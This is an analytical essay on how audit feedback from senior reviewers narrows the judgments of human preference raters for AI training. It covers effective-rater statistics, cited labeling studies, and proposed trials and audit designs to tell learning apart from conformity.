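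Workers still looked to the client for the right answer even when it let them decide for themselves. One potential client sent the Buenos Aires team video of a gas station and let it invent its own vehicle categories. The team worried about what the client expected, and a quality analyst said they tried to guess what it would value most. A reviewer on the team recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, at which point she decided that she "had been wrong all along".

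She may have been, since a client can define its own categories of vehicle. A preference rater might draw the same conclusion about headings and bullet points, but a client can't decide whether users like them.

Few of the workers saw any of this as pressure. On a project that sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity, the labelers told Miceli and colleagues that the right labels were obvious, and their manager said nobody had asked him a question. A lack of complaints is therefore not evidence that raters are using their own judgment.

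The labelers in India sometimes objected, but their objections rarely reached people higher up. One client rejected a batch of images because the labelers hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, although the original guideline didn't ask them to. One labeler pointed out that the distinction made no difference in some images, such as those where a fence would keep the car away from the grass. The company dismissed this as laziness. Only one of the 25 people told Wang and colleagues about a suggestion that the client had adopted, which was for a magnifying-glass icon in the labeling tool.

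Both studies rely on interviews and observation, so they can't show how many labels changed because of a superior's view. The work also differed from preference rating because most of it involved objects visible in pictures.

### Learning from a reviewer or giving in

Some convergence is just raters learning from senior raters. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons why people defer to other people's beliefs: they think the others have better information, or they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. The penalty for a mismatch gives raters a third reason to defer.

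When a pharmacist reviews ratings of answers about medicines, a rater who adopts her view on which painkillers are safe has probably learned something, but if he starts choosing answers with headings only to protect his score, he is only complying with her preference. The difference may show only after she leaves, when he will probably keep her view on painkillers but go back to his own on headings.

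In a third case, the rater sincerely comes to like headings. He will keep choosing them after the pharmacist leaves, and if he becomes a reviewer he will teach the preference to others, so it will spread further than if he had merely complied. A lasting change in a rater's labels therefore doesn't show that the reviewer was right.

How much better informed a reviewer has to be depends on how the project uses the labels. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If all five adopt the judgments of a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, each rater improves by 10 points, but their labels are now identical, so the accuracy of the majority vote falls to 80%. To improve the combined label, the reviewer has to be more accurate than the raters' original majority vote, not just more accurate than each rater.

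On a project that collects one label per item, raters would be more accurate if they copied the reviewer who is right 80% of the time. But they would then repeat his mistakes on every item of the same kind, and the reward model would learn those mistakes as a pattern.

Experiments on group estimates suggest that a group's accuracy depends on how much influence one person has. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarizes an online study in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in a dish. Communication made the group's estimates more accurate in decentralized networks and less accurate in centralized ones. A reviewer who corrects everyone on a team is at the center of a very centralized network. However, according to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, some earlier studies found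 that social influence improves estimates, while others found bias and herding. All of these studies concern quantities with a true value, which many preference comparisons lack.

### How many raters a team is worth

Statisticians have a simple way to measure what a project loses when its raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0, one rater's errors reveal nothing about another's, and at ρ = 1 the errors rise and fall together exactly. The average of *n* labels then has an error variance of

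σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent raters would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 5/3, or 1.67, independent raters. Hiring more people like them barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation between raters' errors | 5 raters are worth | 20 raters are worth | Most that any number is worth |
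|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a project that goes from five raters to 20 pays four times as much but gains the equivalent of less than a quarter of one independent rater.

Nobody seems to have published this figure for a team of preference raters, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates it for nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. On the main test, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent given each item's difficulty, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways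 of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli also estimated that ten human labels for each item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. By the formula, this implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.17 between people. If training under one reviewer raised that correlation to 0.39, the figure for the models, ten labels would be worth 2.2 independent ones. These figures are only a rough guide for preference work, because the test counted any departure from the majority of 100 people as an error, and some departures may have been reasonable disagreements.

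Raters under one reviewer may make similar mistakes, as language models from one family do. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 AI judges, some of which used the same family of model with different prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still did better than any single judge, mainly because the families made different mistakes.

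If raters' errors correlate at 0.5 when they share a reviewer and at 0.1 when they don't, six raters under one reviewer are equivalent to about 1.7 independent raters. With the same number of labels, six raters split evenly among three reviewers are equivalent to about 3.2.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Suppose an independent panel on the kettle project prefers the long answer in 60% of close calls. Before any feedback, each rater agrees with the panel 60% of the time, and the raters' errors are independent of one another. After a year of feedback, every rater chooses the long answer every time.

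| On close calls | Before feedback | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree with each other | 52% | 100% |
| One rater is right | 60% | 60% |
| The majority of 5 raters is right | 68% | 60% |
| The majority of 25 raters is right | 85% | 60% |

After the feedback, all the raters are wrong on the same 40% of close calls, the pairs in which the short answer is better. When the project combines their labels, the reward model is no longer trained on any close call in which a short answer wins. This damage appears only in the combined labels. A manager who tracked only agreement between raters would conclude that the feedback had been a great success, and an independent check of individual raters would show no change.

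Averaging can't repair this. If every rater gives formatted answers an extra *b* points, the expected squared error of the average label is

b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

where ρ now covers only the errors that remain after allowing for the shared bias. The first term doesn't depend on the number of raters. With *b* at 1, σ at 2 and no remaining correlation, going from five raters to 100 reduces the total from 1.8 to 1.04, and no number of raters can reduce it below 1.

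### Judgments constructed on the spot

A reviewer may have the most influence when raters have no settled view on a question. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it.

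To see how common each kind was, they looked at a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, in which some people had unknowingly scored the same exchange more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

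The researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency and classified them using their own reading of the content, so the percentages don't show how many labels in general lack a preference behind them. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

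If a change of wording can move a judgment that far, a reviewer's recent comment could well do the same. A rater who has just read that good answers use headings will probably notice headings in the next pair, and may choose based on them if she has no other basis for choosing. A non-attitude should be even easier to shape, because the rater has no view of her own to give up.

There is also reason to expect the opposite, because a rater who forms a new judgment each time may not carry a lesson from one prompt to the next, and the reviewer might have to repeat it constantly. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't study feedback, so their data can't show which effect is stronger.

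Either way, feedback complicates the test they propose. They treat consistency over time and across wordings as a sign that a preference is genuine. A rater who has learned from feedback always to choose the formatted answer will pass both checks, even though she may have had no opinion about formatting beforehand. On a project with heavy feedback, consistent labels may therefore show only that the raters have learned the reviewer's rule.

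### What a model learns from flawed comparisons

No experiment appears to have compared chatbots trained on a team's labels from before and after the team converged on one reviewer's taste. The nearest evidence comes from *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), which studies what happens when the people or systems supervising a model make many mistakes.

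The researchers first trained models on example answers and then on comparisons, using a common method that doesn't need a separate reward model. In most of the experiments, a small language model supplied both the examples and the comparisons for a larger one. The tasks were mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The first stage worked fairly well, and the larger model outperformed the small one that had taught it. The second stage added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. It did help when the researchers supplied comparisons that always favored the better answer to the math problems.

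Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause is the penalty, also used in OpenAI's summary project, for drifting too far from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the model learns the mistakes in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevents this but also prevents the large changes the model needs to unlearn its earlier mistakes. Ye and colleagues had more success when they used the same comparisons to replace bad example answers with better ones and then retrained the model from scratch.

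People also did the comparison stage, with 30 to 60 seconds for each pair. Their results looked more like those with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people can compare simple answers reasonably well even in a hurry.

The errors in these experiments came from weak models and rushed people, not from a reviewer's taste. Still, one small model made all the comparisons in each simulation, so it repeated its mistakes across items, as a team might after converging on one reviewer. The resemblance is limited because a wrong answer to a math problem is wrong for everyone, while many users do like headings. A model that learns a reviewer's taste may do very well in tests graded by the reviewer's own team, and the developer might see a problem only when other people use it.

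If the penalty is weak, the model might also exaggerate the reviewer's taste. He prefers three headings to none, but training could push the model toward eight. This is a reasonable guess from Ye and colleagues' results, but they didn't test it.

### When convergence is the goal

Raters should converge on the rules that a project is entitled to make. If a company decides that its assistant should give the emergency number first when a user describes a heart attack, an assistant that learned this rule from some raters and its opposite from others would serve users poorly. The labelers Miceli and colleagues interviewed also found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer categories, and some felt overwhelmed without them.

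This argument supports convergence on a standard written down by someone with the authority to set it, but not on whatever a senior reviewer happens to like. If the senior reviewer can point to the clause behind a correction, other reviewers can check whether he applied it properly, and the company can change it. On the kettle project, he could point only to "clear and complete", which doesn't settle whether to use headings.

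The case against convergence is strongest when the goal is to find out what different people want. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judgment about values depends partly on who makes it, and that developers lose this information when they treat raters as interchangeable. The paper objects to majority votes and to having an expert settle disagreements, because each method leaves a single label and no record of who disagreed or why. A model trained on such labels will tend to reflect the dominant view, even for users who don't share it.

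Arzberger and colleagues had 30 crowd workers judge the fairness of short texts. For each judgment, the workers noted which parts of their background seemed relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them and explained their reasoning. The researchers report that this led workers to slow down, consider other perspectives and admit the limits of what they knew, and that some changed their minds.

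The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the labels were better than ordinary ones. The approach could also be expensive. Workers took 32 minutes on average to complete the task, which included only two rounds of labeling. At the study's hourly rate, that cost about £4.80 per person. Some workers found it emotionally demanding to disclose so much about themselves, and raters who depend on a reviewer's approval might be less candid.

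But the concern about lost variety doesn't depend on this method. In the survey of 15,000 people described earlier, preferences among chatbot responses varied widely within each country. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A team with the same mix of tastes would show the developer that neither style suits everyone. If the team converges on long answers, the developer will see near-unanimous support for a style that only 40% of users prefer, and asking more raters from that team will add little information.

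The effective number of raters is also the wrong measure here, because it counts every departure from the true answer as an error. A project that wants to know how tastes vary needs the differences between raters as data.

A single comparison can raise both kinds of question. One response about chest pain may leave out the emergency number and also have a plainer style, and the standard covers only the omission. A reviewer who marks only the overall choice as wrong will push raters to converge on the reviewer's view of both. If the project stores only the corrected label, nobody can later tell what the raters originally preferred. The dataset of comments on the Bangladesh uprising avoids this loss with almost no extra effort by keeping both original labels, the labelers' confidence and the senior validator's decision alongside the final answer.

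## Testing whether feedback improved judgment, and designing it to do so

If agreement scores rise after months of feedback, raters may be judging better, or they may have learned the reviewer's habits, started choosing safer labels or adopted the reviewer's taste. The usual before-and-after figures can't separate these explanations. *TofuEval* (2024) reports that agreement among people checking summaries rose from a kappa of 0.1 to 0.3 after extra training. Kumar and colleagues measured their students' progress against the experts who had taught them. Learning more requires a comparison group and an independent reviewer.

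### A randomized trial

Suppose a project has 200 newly hired raters and ten reviewers. A trial could run as follows:

1. The project picks 100 comparisons typical of its work and splits them into two sets of 50.
2. Every reviewer labels all 100 without seeing anyone else's labels. So does an independent panel working from the same guide.
3. Before any feedback, each rater labels one set, mixed unmarked into ordinary work. Half the raters get the first set and half the second.
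4. Within each reviewer's team, a computer randomly assigns raters to immediate or delayed feedback. Reviewers audit both groups equally, and everyone knows it, but the delayed group doesn't see its results until the trial ends.
5. After eight weeks, each rater labels the other set.
6. The project scores every rater against both the rater's own reviewer and the panel.
7. The delayed group gets its feedback. If its scores then rise too, the trial has in effect repeated itself.

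With ten reviewers, a panel of five and five minutes per item, the extra labeling takes 125 hours.

Because reviewers audit both groups, the difference between them can't come from raters taking more care when someone is checking. Raters may still share corrections in a chat room with colleagues in the other group, which would make the effect of feedback look smaller than it is. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other would reduce this problem but require many more teams.

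The project also has to keep the labels of raters who quit or are removed, since the average can rise just because weaker raters leave. It could suspend removals for eight weeks, or pay departing raters to label the final set. Ordinary quality control often discards such labels. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) threw out the work of annotators who failed regular checks and had other people redo about 360 responses. Doing this is sensible when building a dataset but would ruin a trial. Leaving people out can also change the labels a great deal, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with their most inconsistent raters.

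Suppose the trial gives these results:

| | Immediate feedback | Delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rater's reviewer | 72% → 84% | 72% → 72% |
| Agreement with the panel | 72% → 76% | 72% → 72% |

Raters' agreement with the reviewer rose by 12 points, but only 4 of those points remain when their labels are compared with judgments other than the reviewer's. Practice can't explain the gains, because the scores of the group whose feedback was delayed did not change.

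The formula for expected agreement gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy changed. Suppose the items are two-way choices with right answers, and the reviewer and the panel are each right 90% of the time and err independently. Each point of accuracy that raters gain then adds 0.8 of a point to their agreement with either one. The 4-point gain in agreement with the panel means that raters became 5 points more accurate, which would also have raised their agreement with the reviewer by 4 points. The other 8 points of their gain with the reviewer came from learning to choose as he does, including his mistakes. A manager who saw only the score for agreement with the reviewer would have inferred a 15-point gain in accuracy rather than 5.

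Small trials can't reliably detect the 4-point gain with the panel. With 100 raters in each group, the gain has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With 20, the margin is about 5.5 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Both margins would be wider in practice because some raters learn more than others.

### When the panel shares the reviewer's taste

Panel members may share the reviewer's tastes, especially if they come from the same vendor's senior staff. If the panel and the reviewer both favor long, formatted answers, a rater who learns that taste will agree more often with both, and some of the 4 points will reflect taste too. Recruiting panel members from outside the vendor helps, but many outsiders also like long answers.

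Who belongs on the panel depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and holding some authority of their own as representatives of the public. A panel for labels that apply a company rule could consist of people who wrote the rule but don't audit anyone, while a panel for labels about medical facts needs clinicians.

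When labels concern users' tastes, the panel should be a representative sample of users, and the raters' labels should split in about the same proportions as the panel's. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its role. A trial should likewise report facts, rules and tastes separately.

Items with checkable answers can test raters' judgment without relying on the panel's taste. The project could include pairs in which one response contains a wrong date, a sum that doesn't add up or code that fails to run. The correct response should be long and formatted in half of the pairs, and short and plain in the other half. Suppose raters start at 80% accuracy on both halves. If feedback taught them to check facts, they should improve on both. If it taught them to prefer long responses, they might rise to 90% where the long response is correct and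 fall to 70% where the short one is. Their overall accuracy would still be 80%, so the project has to score the halves separately.

Such items can show whether an apparent improvement in judgment is just a preference for longer answers, but not whether raters have become better judges of tone.

### Three further tests

Projects can also look for particular side effects after a trial, or without one.

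**A project can change the reviewer without telling the raters.** Suppose raters match their old reviewer on 84% of items and a new reviewer, who labels the same items, on 76%. A panel would show the same gap, so the more useful result comes after the raters receive the new reviewer's corrections. If their agreement with the new reviewer then rises to 84% while their agreement with the old one falls to 76%, they have probably switched from predicting one person to predicting another. Raters who had learned to judge the responses better should keep most of what they learned. The project should suspend its removal threshold during the test so that raters don't risk their jobs over a change nobody told them about.

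**Items that raters know nobody will audit.** The project could randomly mark one item in ten as exempt and promise raters that no reviewer will see those labels and that they won't affect anyone's score. Researchers would tell raters that they will compare these labels with the panel's only in aggregate. If raters choose the long answer in 70% of close calls on audited items but 55% on exempt ones, they are choosing it partly to please the reviewer. Raters may also read exempt items less carefully, which would lower their accuracy on exempt items with checkable answers.

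A cautious rater gives fewer 1s and 5s, so her scores vary less from item to item. When a team converges on a shared taste, different raters' scores for the same item vary less. The project should measure both kinds of spread, along with how often raters use ties and skips. If ties rise from 8% to 18% with immediate feedback and stay at 8% without it, raters have probably become more cautious, unless the panel also marks ties on 18% of the items.

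| Test | Better judgment | Predicting the reviewer | Playing safe | Sincerely adopting his taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewer | Labels mostly stay the same | Labels follow the new reviewer | Caution remains | The old taste persists for a while |
| Exempt items | Same labels | The rater's own preferences return | Fewer ties, skips and mild labels | Same labels |
| Spread, ties and skips | Move toward the panel's | No clear prediction | Middle scores, more ties and skips | Raters become more alike |

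Better judgment and a sincerely adopted taste produce much the same results in the first two tests, so only the panel and the checkable items can distinguish between them.

All of these tests need a comparison group of raters working at the same time, because labels also change for reasons other than feedback. Markiewicz and colleagues studied raters who received no individual corrections. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, these raters agreed with their own earlier labels at an average of only 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for everyone else). The researchers point out that perfect self-agreement would also be a bad sign, since it would mean nobody had learned anything. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change a rater's state, and therefore her labels, in ways that persist in the reward model. The effects of a tiring month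 could therefore be mistaken for the effects of feedback.

### Seven design choices

No published experiment appears to have tested any of the following choices on preference raters, so the middle column gives the closest experimental evidence from other work.

| Choice | Closest experimental evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the instructions first | Photographs of building entrances | Writing and updating rules |
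| Separate coaching from removal | None found | A second set of audits |
| Record "reviewer wrong" and "guideline unclear" | None found | Someone to settle disputes |
| Judge reasons as well as labels | Web search results, where nobody graded the reasons | Reviewers' time |
| Hide the rater's answer | Interview-style excerpts with AI suggestions | Reviewers must judge every item themselves |
| Rotate reviewers | Small online tasks, with several changes at once | Conflicting advice |
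| Give no verdict on taste | None found | Less feedback |

A project could test any of them by randomly assigning raters to the old or the new procedure and scoring both groups' labels against a panel's.

### Repairing the instructions first

Correcting hundreds of raters one at a time is a slow way to fix an unclear guide. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared clearer instructions with extra pay. They asked 307 people to mark 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for someone in a wheelchair. One group got a general standard that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. Another got specific rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most two centimeters, and a handrail on any ramp. A third got the rules without the doorstep height limit or the handrail requirement. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus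 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the standard. The bonus raised accuracy by only about two points, from 78.2% to 80.1%. The full rules added 0.4 seconds per image and the bonus about 0.7, so the rules improved accuracy more while adding less time, not counting the time spent writing them.

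The gain is large partly because one of the researchers made the answer key by applying the full rules. Someone with only the general standard might reasonably call a ramp without a handrail accessible, and that answer would be marked wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people follow a specific rule better than they guess it. A company needs raters to follow its rule when the decision is its own to make, such as whether warmth outranks brevity.

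Rules can't cover every case. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, tried to write detailed definitions for crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers found the definitions long and still ambiguous, and each new batch of pages brought new borderline cases, so the researchers went back to brief instructions. They note that Google's very detailed guidelines for the same kind of work contain the instruction "use your judgment" 22 times. A preference project would do best to write rules for common conflicts and leave rare ones to judgment.

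### Separating coaching from removal decisions

A rater should be able to tell her coach that she doesn't understand a clause, but she is less likely to do so if the coach's verdict could lead to her removal. One solution is for the coach to discuss a sample of items that never counts toward her score, while other reviewers score a separate random sample for decisions about removal. The coach's habits then can't affect her score, so she gains nothing by imitating them. If each sample has 20 items and auditing each item takes five minutes, the second sample adds 100 minutes per rater in every round.

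Reviewers may also become too generous when their ratings have no consequences. Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd Guilds*, recruited 300 Mechanical Turk workers for a two-week experiment in which workers assessed random samples of one another's work in double-blind reviews. In the guild group, workers were assessed by someone one level above them and received the comments, and the ratings determined promotion. The control group also assessed work, but nobody received the results and there were no levels.

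Ratings averaged 2.5 out of 4 in the guild group and 3.0 in the control group. The correlation between ratings and workers' accuracy on test items with known answers was 0.36 in the guild group and 0.18 in the control group, and only the guild correlation was statistically significant. Whiting and colleagues think guild assessors were more discerning because their ratings had consequences. But this difference in significance doesn't establish that the two correlations differ, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

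Accuracy was about three points higher in the guild group, but with a p-value of 0.07, the experiment did not establish that the system made workers better. Comments in the guild group were shorter and more direct, while those from control workers tended to be sympathetic and unsure. A preference project that separates coaching from removal should therefore check whether its coaches still point out mistakes plainly.

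### Recording "reviewer wrong" and "guideline unclear"

Most audit forms treat a mismatch as the rater's error. Adding two outcomes, "reviewer error" and "unclear guide", would let a project count those causes too. Suppose a rater matches the reviewer on 41 of 50 items. On a second look, the reviewer was wrong on two of the nine mismatches and the guide was unclear on three. Crediting her with the two and excluding the three raises her score from 82% to 91% (43 of 47).

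Real preference data suggests that many mismatches would not be rater errors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences over length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, prompts that allowed more than one reading in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

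These disagreements were between raters, so the figures for disagreements between raters and reviewers may differ. Assigning a cause also takes judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). *Beyond Consensus* (2026) offers a simpler scheme that traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator. That may be as much detail as a busy reviewer can record reliably.

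Raters can help find faulty items if the form lets them flag problems. For the dataset described in *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), seven people answered multiple-choice questions and explained their answers. During training they could flag a question as "not clear or ambiguous", and they kept flagging ones that referred to a video they couldn't see. The researchers removed every question of that type. In an ordinary audit, the researchers might have marked the raters' answers wrong and sent them corrections.

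Reviewers have little reason to record their own mistakes, so a second person should settle the disputed items. That takes time, but the project team learns which guideline clauses need rewriting and which reviewers need training.

### Judging the reasons as well as the label

Asking for a reason may improve a label even if nobody reads the reason. Kutlu and colleagues had workers judge the relevance of 700 web pages, either by giving only a label or by also copying two or three supporting sentences from the page. They compared the labels with those in an established test collection, so workers couldn't have learned the researchers' taste. Individual workers' accuracy at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones was 65% without the excerpt and 80% with it. After at least 20 tasks, workers took 29 seconds per task with the excerpt and 27 without.

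Both versions paid the same, so some workers may have avoided the one that looked like more work. But experienced workers did a similar share of both versions, and experienced and inexperienced workers alike were more accurate when the task required excerpts. The researchers suspect that the requirement makes people think harder and makes careless guessing less worthwhile.

A preference rater could copy the sentence from each response that mattered most to her choice. If she copies a sentence that gives the wrong boiling point, a reviewer knows that she caught the error, whatever label she gave. *TofuEval* used written explanations similarly, to see whether the annotator's reasoning or the guidelines were at fault. Copying also gives raters less room than writing explanations does to use phrases that a reviewer is known to like, which is a danger when raters are held accountable for how they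 reach their judgments.

Quotations work badly for omissions, because a rater can't quote something the response left out, such as an emergency number. Kutlu and colleagues had the same problem with irrelevant pages, since one irrelevant passage doesn't prove that the rest of the page is irrelevant. For omissions, raters would have to write a short reason in their own words.

The experiment supports asking workers for reasons. Nobody graded the excerpts or sent workers feedback on them, so the benefit of auditing those reasons is still a guess.

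### Hiding the rater's answer from the reviewer

People who see an answer first tend to agree with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked 410 crowd workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. When workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels matched 40% of a language model's labels, compared with between 81% and 87% when they saw the model's suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident, but they worked no faster. An earlier study of grammar labels, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), found that people produced worse labels by editing a program's output than by starting from scratch.

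Experts seem less suggestible, but they can still be influenced. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed screening records of 1.1 million women in England, where two readers examine each mammogram. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they were blinded to it. Among recalled women, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% otherwise. But first readers, whom blinding can't have influenced, also recalled fewer women where it was used, so part of the difference reflects differences between screening centers.

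In an audit, the reviewer is usually senior to the rater, which may somewhat protect the reviewer from being swayed by the rater's label. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed less often with colleagues less experienced than themselves. Hiding the rater's name also matters. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time soon form an opinion of that person, and may then miss errors or judge acceptable work too harshly.

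The strongest evidence against hiding the answer comes from another part of the web search experiment. Four reviewers saw the first worker's label and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the label. Kutlu and colleagues report that reviewers fixed 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. Those results seem to be for the majority vote of all five people, which was right 96% of the time. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%. The excerpt probably helped, since a reviewer could check it instead of searching the whole page.

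A project can have both benefits if the reviewer labels the item first, then sees the rater's label and reasons and decides whether to change his mind. The form should store both answers. The agreement score would use the first, and any correction to the rater would use the second.

The main drawback is that the auditor has to read every item as carefully as a rater does. He will also disagree more often, and someone has to settle those cases. In the Scottish data, a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.4 sent 36 more cases per thousand to a third reader than a pair with a kappa of 0.8.

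### Rotating reviewers

Rotating reviewers without telling raters who will check an item keeps them from tailoring their labels to one person. The guild experiment used a version of this, in which workers never knew who had assessed them. But it also introduced levels, comments and higher recommended pay, so its results don't isolate the effect of anonymity.

Rotation needs enough reviewers with different tastes. After two weeks, the guild had 151 workers at the lowest level, 30 at the second, 13 at the third and 2 at the top, so anyone at the third level could expect one of the same two assessors each time. The guild also had no written standard for any level. Members of each level decided through their ratings who could join them, so a shared taste could persist after the people who first held it had left. One worker complained that assessors tried to show they deserved their own rank by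 being "overly judgmental."

Whiting and colleagues recognized that senior members could become an oligarchy, so they had workers at every level evaluate the assessments. They funded the system by withholding 10% of workers' earnings, which paid for one review after every ten tasks. Preference raters would have good reason to object to funding their own audits, so the employer should pay for them.

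Rotating reviewers can also give raters contradictory advice. For example, one reviewer may ask for more warmth and another may call it padding. A project should treat such a conflict as a sign that the guide is unclear. Rotation also loses the benefit of feedback from a familiar colleague, which was associated with larger effects in medicine. A project could keep some of that benefit by giving each rater one regular coach and rotating only the reviewers who score the rater's work.

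### Giving no verdict on matters of taste

If a reviewer prefers the response the rater rejected but can't cite a clause of the guide or a checkable fact, he could record his preference without sending her a correction. Her label would stand, and the item wouldn't count toward her score. She would then have no reason to learn his taste and little chance to do so.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues did something similar for their 2025 dataset of explanations. Their annotation guide included solved questions but no sample explanations, because they didn't want to suggest what a good explanation looks like. They checked explanations only for format and length, and otherwise gave no feedback on them unless it was absolutely necessary. The multiple-choice answers had a key, so the researchers marked those during training and returned them for annotators to learn from.

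The explanations varied a great deal in tone and depth. Some annotators wrote for researchers or students, one wrote for a general audience, and another was frustrated at not knowing who the readers were. No comparison group received feedback on explanations, so we can't tell how much variety was preserved by not giving it. The annotator's frustration shows that a project should still tell people what they need to know about the task, such as who will read the result.

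Reviewers could abuse the option by calling every difficult case a matter of taste to avoid explaining anything. They could also stretch a vague clause like "clear and complete" to justify verdicts based on their own preferences. A project can catch both problems by giving some of the same items to a second reviewer and comparing how often each declines to give a verdict.

A developer who wants to know where users differ has to change the training method as well as the audit, because keeping divided labels is of limited use if the developer trains on them in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every rater's label. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response were better at identifying disputed pairs.
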